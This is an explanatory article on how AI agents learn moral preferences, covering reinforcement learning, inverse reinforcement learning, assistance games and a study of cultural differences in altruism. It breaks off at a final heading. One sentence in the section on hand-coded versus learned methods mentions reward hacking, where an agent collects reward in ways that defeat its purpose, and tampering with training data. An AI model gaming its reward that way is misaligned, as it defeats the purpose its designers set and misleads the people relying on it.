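# Learning human moral preferences for AI agents from data and simulated environments

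## What it means for an agent to learn moral preferences

Research on learning moral preferences studies how an AI agent can learn to rank its options on moral grounds, such as harm, fairness or duty. An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment, whether a simple program, a robot, or a language model that operates other software. The research belongs partly to machine ethics, which concerns building machines that act acceptably, and partly to value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems serve what people value. Most of its methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

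An agent that assigns places in transitional housing, an intensive form of help for homeless households, has to prevent households from becoming homeless again. It must also weigh how badly each applicant needs the place and whether it is fair to pass over someone who has waited for months. Caseworkers in St. Louis made such choices without an explicit formula between 2007 and 2014, and Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, tried to recover their rules from the records. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a household that received a service above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Decision trees at most four questions deep scored 0.87 for transitional housing and 0.76 for emergency shelter, while much larger tree models scored 0.94 and 0.95. This suggests that the caseworkers were consistent, but that rules short enough to write on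 a page did not capture a good part of their consistency.

That gap is the practical argument for learning moral preferences instead of listing them. It does not show that the caseworkers were right, since a consistent prejudice would be just as predictable. General-purpose language models do not close the gap unaided. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested such models on homelessness services and found that they had limited ability to predict real allocations. Learning moral preferences is still a current need because language models already act as proxies for people's preferences, as autonomous agents and as central decision-makers, as *Fair Like Us?* (2026) observes.

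### One housing unit, two days

A simplified version of the housing case can introduce the technical vocabulary. One unit is available. Today a household in moderate need applies. Tomorrow a household in severe need will apply with probability 0.8; otherwise nobody will. Whoever gets the unit keeps it.

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, which here means the unit, the applicants and the chances of different applicants turning up. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as "unit free, household in moderate need applying". The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, here either giving the unit or holding it. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. Suppose it assigns 5 to housing a household in moderate need, 10 to housing one in severe need, and 0 to an empty unit.

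*Discounting* shrinks rewards that arrive later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward one day away counts for γ times its face value. Giving the unit today earns 5. Holding it earns γ × 0.8 × 10, or 8γ, on average. At γ = 0.9 holding is worth 7.2 and is the better action; at γ = 0.5 it is worth 4 and the agent should give the unit away at once. The moral weights are the same in both cases, and impatience alone reverses the decision. Changing the weights can reverse it too: if severe need earns 6 instead of 10, holding is worth only 4.32 even at γ = 0.9. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general form of the agent's goal, which is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

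E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the action and r the reward function.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and actions from a person doing the task. For example, a caseworker's demonstration might show that they held aid when someone with moderate need applied, then gave it when someone with severe need applied. It contains no reward numbers or discount factor, so anyone who wants those has to infer them.

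Reinforcement learning finds a good policy when the odds aren't known in advance. The agent starts by choosing roughly at random and runs through the two days thousands of times, usually in a simulation. Each time it gives the unit away, it receives 5. Each time it holds the unit, it ends with 10 or nothing, and its estimate of the discounted value of holding settles near 7.2. It shifts towards the action with the higher estimate but still tries the other occasionally in case the estimate is wrong. Some algorithms store these estimates in a table, with one for every pair of state and action. Others adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high reward. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. This lets the agent act in states it has never encountered, though it may act badly in them.

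The same procedure fine-tunes a language model, that is, continues the training of a model that has already learned to write from large amounts of text. In the usual set-up, which Lambert describes, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. A *reward model*, which developers train on people's comparisons between replies, supplies the score. The episode normally ends after one reply, so there is no discounting. Because the model starts out capable, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original:

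E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved, and a larger λ keeps the model closer to where it began. To train a language model as a housing agent, a developer can let the reply be "give" or "hold" and compute the reward from a written rule instead of a reward model.

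### Preference, taste, norm, value and truth

A moral preference is a person's ranking of actions or outcomes on moral grounds, while a taste is a ranking by how much the person likes them. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, use the legalisation of marijuana to show that the same position can rest on either. Two people would give the same survey answer if one wants marijuana legal because they enjoy using it and the other because they think prohibition is wrong. The first probably would not end a friendship over the matter, while the second is surer of the position and less tolerant of people who reject it.

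A third person might support legalisation because most people around them now do, which is closer to following a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm on this account, because people would do it whatever others did. A moral preference depends less on what other people do or think. In one experiment that Novak and Skitka describe, students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists and later joined an online discussion in which every other apparent member disagreed with them. Students with stronger moral convictions were better at resisting the majority.

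Norms can also bind people who would rather escape them. Starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the kill. The norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone, although an observer would have seen no sharing.

A value is more general than a preference. Two caseworkers may both value fairness, yet one prefers a lottery among applicants and the other prefers the household that has waited longest. People can also share a preference for different reasons, as when two caseworkers put the same family first, one to spare the children harm and the other to keep a promise. There are good reasons to keep the two terms separate, although Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, use "moral value" and "moral preference" interchangeably for an internal representation of a moral principle.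 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and concludes that preferences are useful evidence about values but the wrong target in themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of addiction, where a method that infers values from choices would count the craving as something the person values.

If there are moral truths, they would hold regardless of what people preferred. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared people with language models on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness, and Patient A has no such history. Among the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A, whereas most of the 19 model configurations chose a random draw nearly every time. Training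 on the human answers would presumably move the models towards Patient A. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether that would make the models better, since there is no consensus that past behaviour should count.

Norms can differ from moral truth just as easily. Nichols (2026) records in *Moral Learning* that parts of Korea forbid marriage between first cousins, Saudi Arabia permits it, and parts of south India forbid it only when the cousins' parents are siblings of the same sex. At most one of these rules could be correct everywhere. People's own views about whether morality is objective offer little help. Novak and Skitka report that people with a strong moral conviction find it as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, while *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* cites recent studies in which people, when asked directly, mostly did not treat morality as objective fact. The two findings may be compatible,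 since one concerns strong convictions and the other concerns morality in general.

Nichols takes moral learning in people to mean acquiring norms and values. Work on artificial agents in effect uses a weaker standard, by which an agent has learned a person's moral preference when its choices, or the scores that guide them, rank options as that person would on moral grounds, in new cases as well as in training. The housing agent that holds the unit because 7.2 exceeds 5 can meet that standard without acting for any moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, find that the turn to reinforcement learning has led researchers to neglect the philosophical literature, and they look to that literature for clearer criteria for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral.

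### Where the moral information comes from

The designer of a housing agent could start from what caseworkers do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats it as one of several indirect approaches, attractive because nobody has to state the moral principles. But IRL assumes that conduct reflects preference, and moral preference in particular. Records of the Ik hunting alone would mislead a method that relied on this assumption.

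The designer could instead ask people to judge whether an act is acceptable, or which of two patients should get the kidney. A model trained on their answers can score options that nobody was asked about. The Moral Machine experiment, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) cites, collected the intuitions of millions of people about trade-offs facing autonomous vehicles. This approach assumes that people's answers reveal what matters to them when they act, or what ought to matter. But behaviour and judgment can contradict each other. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported tolerant treatment of Chinese people in the United States at a time when anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. An agent that learned from the conduct LaPiere saw would have been more decent than one that learned from the attitudes.

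The remaining option is to write the reward by hand and let the agent practise in a simulation. Such an *explicit moral reward* expresses a moral rule or theory as a formula. The choice of formula carries the moral content, as a scoring rule from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, illustrates. They had language models hand out paid work, in the form of tasks, to 12 recipients of unequal ability, and scored each model by

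(1 − Gini) × return on investment

where the Gini coefficient is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when a single recipient gets them all. A simple rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks scored 36.5. A rule that favoured the most productive recipients scored 31.2, and the best of the 20 language models scored 30.1. On return alone the productive rule would have won easily, by 122 to 39. Shi and colleagues used their formula to grade models and not to train them, but a designer who adopted it as a reward would be taking the same position on how much equality is worth.

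An agent learns *from people* only when it learns from their behaviour or stated judgments. An agent trained on an explicit moral reward learns to satisfy the reward formula, and nothing in its training could reveal that the formula is wrong. Some designs combine the two approaches, for instance by using a model of human judgments to supply the reward in a simulated world.

### Between hand-coded rules and learning from data

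Tennant and colleagues place these methods on a continuum that extends Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's older distinction between top-down and bottom-up machine ethics. At the top-down end, designers write rules and the system obeys them. Regulators can read such rules and check compliance. But terms like "harm" are hard to define across settings, and rules can conflict, as "Never leave a unit empty while someone needs it" and "keep a place for the neediest" do in the two-day problem. Tennant and colleagues recall Isaac Asimov's story of a robot that stands motionless because a step in either direction would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws.

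They place IRL and fine-tuning on human feedback at the bottom-up end. These methods can learn preferences that people find hard to formulate, and can adapt as those preferences change. But they need a great deal of experience and offer no guarantees. An agent may engage in reward hacking, collecting reward in ways that defeat its purpose, and an attacker may tamper with the training data.

Tennant and colleagues argue for the middle of the range, and the methods they find there differ a good deal:

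- A logic-based supervisor removes forbidden actions, and the agent learns to choose among the rest. This lies nearest the hand-coded end.
- Explicit moral rewards fix the principle in a formula and leave the agent to discover the conduct that satisfies it.
- In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, language models judge replies against written principles, and their judgments train the reward model. This lies nearest the learned end.

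Placing methods on a single scale from rules to data conflates where the moral content comes from with how the agent acquires its behaviour. With an explicit moral reward, the designer writes the moral content by hand, as with Asimov's laws, and the agent learns only the behaviour. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) instead relies on people's judgments for both the features that matter morally in choosing who gets a kidney and the weight of each feature. Both methods are hybrids, but the first is vulnerable to the designer's mistakes and the second to the public's prejudices.

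*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* proposes combining the two sources, with pre-defined rewards as a transparent base and learned reward models on top to follow the preferences of particular users. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to a similar scheme, in which ethical rules constrain what a machine learns from observation. If the machine still learns ethical norms within those constraints, it is treating what people do as what they ought to do. The objection applies to any method that draws moral content from human data. Explicit rewards avoid it only because a designer has already decided what the agent ought to value, and Tennant and colleagues leave open who should make that decision.

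## How inverse reinforcement learning turns behaviour into a reward

Stuart Russell defined the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his definition. The inputs are measurements of a person's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the person could perceive, and a model of the environment. The output is the reward function that the person is optimising.

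In the two-day housing problem, the inputs would be a log of the caseworker's decisions, the applicants the caseworker saw, and the 0.8 chance that a household in severe need applies tomorrow. Most methods also take the discount factor as known. The output would be two rewards, r_mod for housing a household in moderate need and r_sev for housing one in severe need.

To get from the log to those numbers, an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward leads to their actions (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The simplest assumption is that people always take the best available action. Under it, a caseworker who holds the unit must value the gamble of waiting until tomorrow at least as highly as giving the unit to today's applicant. But if the caseworker holds it only because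 a supervisor insists, the same log contains no information about how the caseworker weighs need.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying

A designer could train a model to predict the person's action from the situation. This is *behavioural cloning*, and it needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment. A clone trained on the housing log learns to hold the unit when a household in moderate need applies.

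Suppose the chance of a severe case tomorrow falls from 0.8 to 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 10 for giving the unit to a severe case, holding it is now worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7. That is less than the reward of 5 for giving it away today, so the caseworker would do that. The clone keeps holding the unit because its training never connected that action to the odds of a severe case. An agent that had learned the rewards could recalculate the value of holding and give the unit away.

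Researchers expected inverse reinforcement learning to help in new situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where repeating an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different on every trip.

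Abbeel and Ng also tested the idea on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. One competing agent copied the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL agent came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying agent needed. But the test favoured IRL, because the expert was a program that behaved optimally, the true reward had exactly the form the algorithm assumed, and the agent did not have to learn how the grid worked from the demonstrations.

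### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Label the person's chosen action in each state a₁. The choice is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ⪰ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the chosen action and the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the person can expect from there if they keep taking the chosen action. Multiplying this by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the two actions in the expected value of the next state. The condition ⪰ 0 means that the chosen action must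 be at least as good as the alternative in every state.

For a caseworker who holds today and houses a severe case tomorrow, the condition reduces to r_mod ≤ 0.72 × r_sev, with r_sev ≥ 0. Setting r_mod to 5 and r_sev to 10 satisfies it. Setting both to 0 also satisfies it, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the person's action better than the next best one by the widest margin, and they penalised large rewards to keep the answer simple. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

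The choice of preference matters even in this small problem. If rewards can range from −10 to 10, the widest total gap comes from r_sev = 10 and r_mod = −10, which treats housing a family in moderate need as harmful. Adding a penalty of 1.5 per unit of reward moves r_mod to 0. Both answers reproduce the caseworker's log perfectly, but a reward helps in new situations only if it is close enough to the right one. When the chance of a severe case falls to 0.3, an agent with either reward still holds the unit, as the clone did.

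### Matching what the behaviour brings about

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The value of a policy π is then

w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Here φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at time t, and w lists their weights. The *feature expectations*, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature under the policy π.

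In the housing problem, let the features be "moderate household housed" and "severe household housed". Holding the unit has feature expectations of (0, 0.72), and giving it away has (1, 0). With weights of 5 and 10, holding is worth 5 × 0 + 10 × 0.72 = 7.2 and giving it away is worth 5, as before. An agent that matches the caseworker's (0, 0.72) does as well as the caseworker whatever the weights are. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the caseworker's, its expected reward is at most ε lower, provided the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1.

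The algorithm closes that distance in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when the widest margin is below ε; otherwise return to step 2.

The designer then inspects the collection of policies and picks one, or has the agent choose among them at random, in proportions that make the mix match the expert.

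One of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style meant avoiding collisions above all, and the "nasty" style meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles, giving collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. Because this kind of algorithm learns whatever goal the demonstrator pursues, the moral preferences it learns depend heavily on who gives the demonstrations. They depend just as much on who chooses the features. If nobody includes waiting time among the features of a housing decision, no choice of weights can represent the view that it is unfair to pass over someone who has waited for months.

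### Allowing for mistakes

Real caseworkers are not perfectly consistent. Suppose one holds the unit nine times out of ten and gives it away the tenth time, in identical circumstances. If people always take the best action, the two options must be exactly equal in value, so a single lapse rules out rewards of 5 and 10.

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the strict rule with a probability:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp( β Q*(s, a; R) )

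Q* is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, which is 7.2 for holding the unit and 5 for giving it away. In the *Boltzmann model*, better actions are exponentially more likely, and β (α in Ramachandran and Amir) measures how reliably the person picks them. The caseworker chooses at random when β = 0, and the lapses disappear as β grows. At β = 1 the chance of holding is 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)), or 90%, so with rewards of 5 and 10 we would expect about one lapse in ten, as in the log.

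They then applied Bayes' rule, which combines prior expectations with evidence:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The result is a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single answer. The prior P(R) can include background knowledge, for instance that most states in a planning problem carry little reward. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case that returns the most probable reward under one particular prior when the person's policy is optimal and fully known. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent facing this uncertainty does best, on average, by acting on the mean of the candidate rewards.

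In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and somewhat suboptimal simulated demonstrators, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produced estimates substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper that proposes a remedy for the basic method's heavy computation, explains that the method must work out the best behaviour again for each reward it considers, perhaps thousands of times.

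Maximum-entropy IRL deals with imperfect behaviour by assigning probabilities to whole courses of action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method: many different policies can produce the same feature expectations, and the method has no principled way to choose among them. Their solution was to take the probability distribution that matches the person's features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which is what maximising entropy means. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

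P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the average feature counts in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. It raises the weight of any feature that people's paths contain more of, lowers the others, and stops when the two sets of counts agree.

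An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how the maximum-entropy model differs from a Boltzmann model of single actions. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other later splits into routes 1 and 2. In the Boltzmann model, a driver takes route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each, only because of where the roads fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

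Ziebart and colleagues collected records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After discarding unsuitable trips, they fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and used it to predict the other 7,403 from their start and end points. Its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a rule that always picked the fastest route. Inferring what drivers care about therefore predicted routes clearly better than assuming that they care only about time, while the choice between the two models of noise mattered much less. The method suits roads because a turn always leads to the same street. For problems with chance outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is untrue of the two-day housing problem.

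### A worked example: sharing one time in five

When a choice has no later consequences, the action model and the path model give the same formula. Suppose a person repeatedly decides whether to share some coins with a stranger or keep them, and shares in 20% of choices. Under the Boltzmann model,

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_share − r_keep)))

Setting the left side to 0.2 gives β(r_share − r_keep) = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If β = 1, sharing is worth 1.39 less to this person than keeping.

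To predict a different choice, the reward has to be split into parts. Suppose sharing cost the person three coins, and each coin is worth 1. Then

r_share − r_keep = g − 3 = −1.39

so g, the worth the person attaches to having shared, is 1.61. Now let sharing cost only one coin. The difference becomes 1.61 − 1 = 0.61, and the predicted rate of sharing is 1/(1 + exp(−0.61)), or about 65%. At a cost of two coins it would be about 40%. A clone that had learned "share one time in five" would predict 20% at every price.

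Someone who keeps the coins four times out of five looks selfish, but the split describes them as caring about sharing and finding it expensive. However, g may not be a moral preference, since it could equally be a desire to be thanked.

The 65% prediction depends on assumptions about β and the worth of a coin that can't be checked from the 20% alone. If each coin is worth only 0.5 to this person, the same calculation predicts 40% at a price of one coin. If a coin is worth 1 but β is 2, it predicts 93%. Predictions about prices depend only on β multiplied by the worth of a coin, so observing the same person at a second price would be enough to determine the forecast, but ordinary records often don't include one.

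### When the person is trying to be understood

The methods so far learn only by watching a person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using them to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from someone's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot how to do it. It would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are, and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't account for such teaching or questions, because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task.

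Cooperative IRL, also called an *assistance game*, makes the situation a game for two players. A parameter θ fixes the reward. The person knows θ, while the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both act in the same environment and both receive the same payoff, so the best pair of policies maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where aₜᴴ is the person's action and aₜᴿ the agent's. Because the payoff is shared, the person gains by teaching and the agent gains by learning, without a separate reward for either.

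An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how an efficient demonstration can mislead a robot. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are slightly better. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the person acts like this expert, it would infer that θ is below 0.5, use the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

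Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot, which learned by maximum-entropy IRL, did better on every measure when the simulated person taught instead of performing. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the expert behaviour that IRL assumes, because they benefit from doing so. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found another form of teaching in a cooking game, where the person sometimes does best to wait because picking up an ingredient might mislead the robot about the recipe.

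The agent can decide whether to ask the caseworker a question in the same way. Suppose the housing agent knows that a severe case is worth 10 but thinks the caseworker is equally likely to value a moderate case at 5 or at 8. Without more information, it uses the average, 6.5, and holds the unit, because holding has an expected value of 7.2. If it could ask, it would hold the unit when the answer was 5 and give it away when the answer was 8, which raises the expected value to 7.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.4, but an agent already certain of the reward would never ask.

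### From toy games to Minecraft

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the agent needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes assistance games much easier to solve than general games with hidden information, though still hard. Previous work used fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct block placed or removed adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

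PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best variant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates the two things that PPO had to learn at once. One part of its neural network predicts the plan, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's work from about 200 actions to 158.

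AssistanceZero also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with it than alone. Participants built the same house repeatedly, alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

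Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant, so they compared several models of human behaviour. A model trained by PPO to approximate Boltzmann behaviour predicted real builders' actions very poorly and worked far too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, when people had finished 25%. Behavioural cloning predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built 41%, when people had built 80%. A combination of cloning and planning had built 75% by then, also predicted actions well, and produced the best assistants. These results suggest that the Boltzmann model, though its simplicity makes it convenient for inference, can describe people poorly on long tasks.

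Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how the approach might extend to language models, with chat messages as the actions and a second model judging whether the user's task was done. Extending it to moral preferences raises other difficulties. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that cooperative IRL learns values only implicitly, so nobody can inspect the agent's definition of safety or fairness. The Minecraft builders could see their plan as a transparent blueprint, whereas a caseworker deciding between two families has none and may be working out what matters while making the choice.

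## What inverse reinforcement learning has recovered about altruism and competing values

Three studies have used IRL to learn moral preferences. In one, IRL learned from people who could give up points to help a stranger. In the other two, it learned from programs whose values the researchers had set in advance, so they could check the inferred values against the ones they had set.

### The gift of an onion

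Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an agent could learn how altruistic a group of people is by watching them play a cooking game. Two chefs work in kitchens side by side, and each earns 10 points for every three-onion soup they deliver. The left-hand chef is near the onions, while the right-hand chef has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a "cooperation bridge" for the other to collect, but this takes time, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

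Participants played three rounds. In rounds 1 and 3 they had the easy kitchen, and their partner in the hard kitchen called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they had the hard kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, had a partner that shared its onions, and the rest had one that never did. Participants did not know that their partner was always a program.

The 300 participants all lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist. In round 1, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28). An earlier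 version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing, so a person's group is a poor guide to how much they will share.

### What the algorithm learned

For training, the researchers cut round 1 into 2,958 short traces. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. In 476 traces (16%), the onion went on the bridge. The researchers then ran maximum-entropy IRL, with a small neural network as the reward function, on four sets of traces: those of the White participants, those of the Latino participants, all that ended in sharing, and all that ended in cooking. The last two sets gave them a fully altruistic agent and a non-altruistic one for comparison.

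They summarised each reward function by its *sharing ratio*:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

If a reward function gave an average of 0.3 per step on the way to the bridge and 0.6 on the way to the pot, the ratio would be 0.5. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino participants, on White participants and on cooking alone. Even the non-altruistic agent had a ratio above zero, because both kinds of trace include rewarded steps such as holding an onion. The ratio compares how a reward function scores the two kinds of behaviour, not how often the agent shares.

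The reward functions can also be inspected feature by feature. Both groups' functions put a high value on onions in the chef's own pot, as one would expect of people trying to score. They differed in the value they gave to the onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion. With the chef's own onions set at 1, the other chef having one was worth 0.08 in the function learned from White participants and 0.27 in the one from Latino participants. This does not mean one group was three times as altruistic as the other, since their actual rates of sharing differed by a factor of less than two.

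Some of the difference between the groups may come from their gender mix. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in round 1. Oliveira and colleagues report that the gender effect was twice the size of the group effect. The group difference remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics, but the IRL training did not adjust for these factors.

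The choice of features also limits how the learned rewards can be interpreted. The network's inputs describe the chef's position and direction, and whether there are onions in the pot, on the bridge or in either chef's hands. They leave out the call for help, the scores and the other chef's longer walk. One participant might share because the kitchens are unfair, another because the partner asked, and a third out of curiosity about the bridge. The researchers suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture fairness, but a reward function with these inputs cannot distinguish between these motives.

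### New kitchens and a new game

Counting onions would have revealed the group difference without IRL. Oliveira and colleagues accept that imitating each group would also produce agents that behave like its average member. They favor a reward function because it can carry over to new situations, and they tested this in two ways.

They first moved the onions, counters and players to make six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. With no further training, the agent based on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents' ratios were relatively high where sharing was quick.

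Changing the distance changes how much a player gives up to make the gift, as in the earlier coin-sharing example. Nobody played in the new kitchens, so there was no human behaviour to check the prediction against. The result shows that the two reward functions keep their order when the floor plan changes, but it doesn't show that the two groups of people would keep theirs.

The second test uses money instead of cooking. An AI agent starts with 5 units and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, each agent loses 1 unit, or occasionally 2, and the AI agent chooses whether to donate 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2.

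To transfer the learned values from the onion task to the money task, the researchers matched the features by hand, treating "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". The AI agent then received a reward of 1 for each step on which it had money, plus 0.08 or 0.27, depending on the learned value, for each step on which the other agent did. It lost 1 for running out. The agent with the Latino participants' value donated more often. Both agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other had run out, and this pattern held when the length of the game and the expenses were changed.

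Once the researchers had entered 0.08 and 0.27 into the new game, the second agent was almost bound to be the more generous. By a rough calculation, a donation to someone with nothing keeps them in money for about one step, which is worth 0.08 to the first agent and 0.27 to the second. If the donor later runs out of money for a step because of the gift, it loses a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. Giving is therefore worthwhile when the risk of running out is below about 4% for the first agent and 14% for the second.

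Most of the generalisation therefore happened when the researchers matched the features. They could reasonably have treated "onion on bridge" as "I have just made a gift" instead, and an agent with that reward would be rewarded for donating even to someone who was already rich. Which version is right depends on why people shared their onions, and the game provides no evidence about that. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and they want future agents to learn general features from many tasks.

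No people played the donation game either. The researchers propose having Latino and White participants play it, and say a mismatch with the agents' behaviour would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. That experiment would be the first real test of whether the learned values carry over.

### What a minute of play shows about a culture

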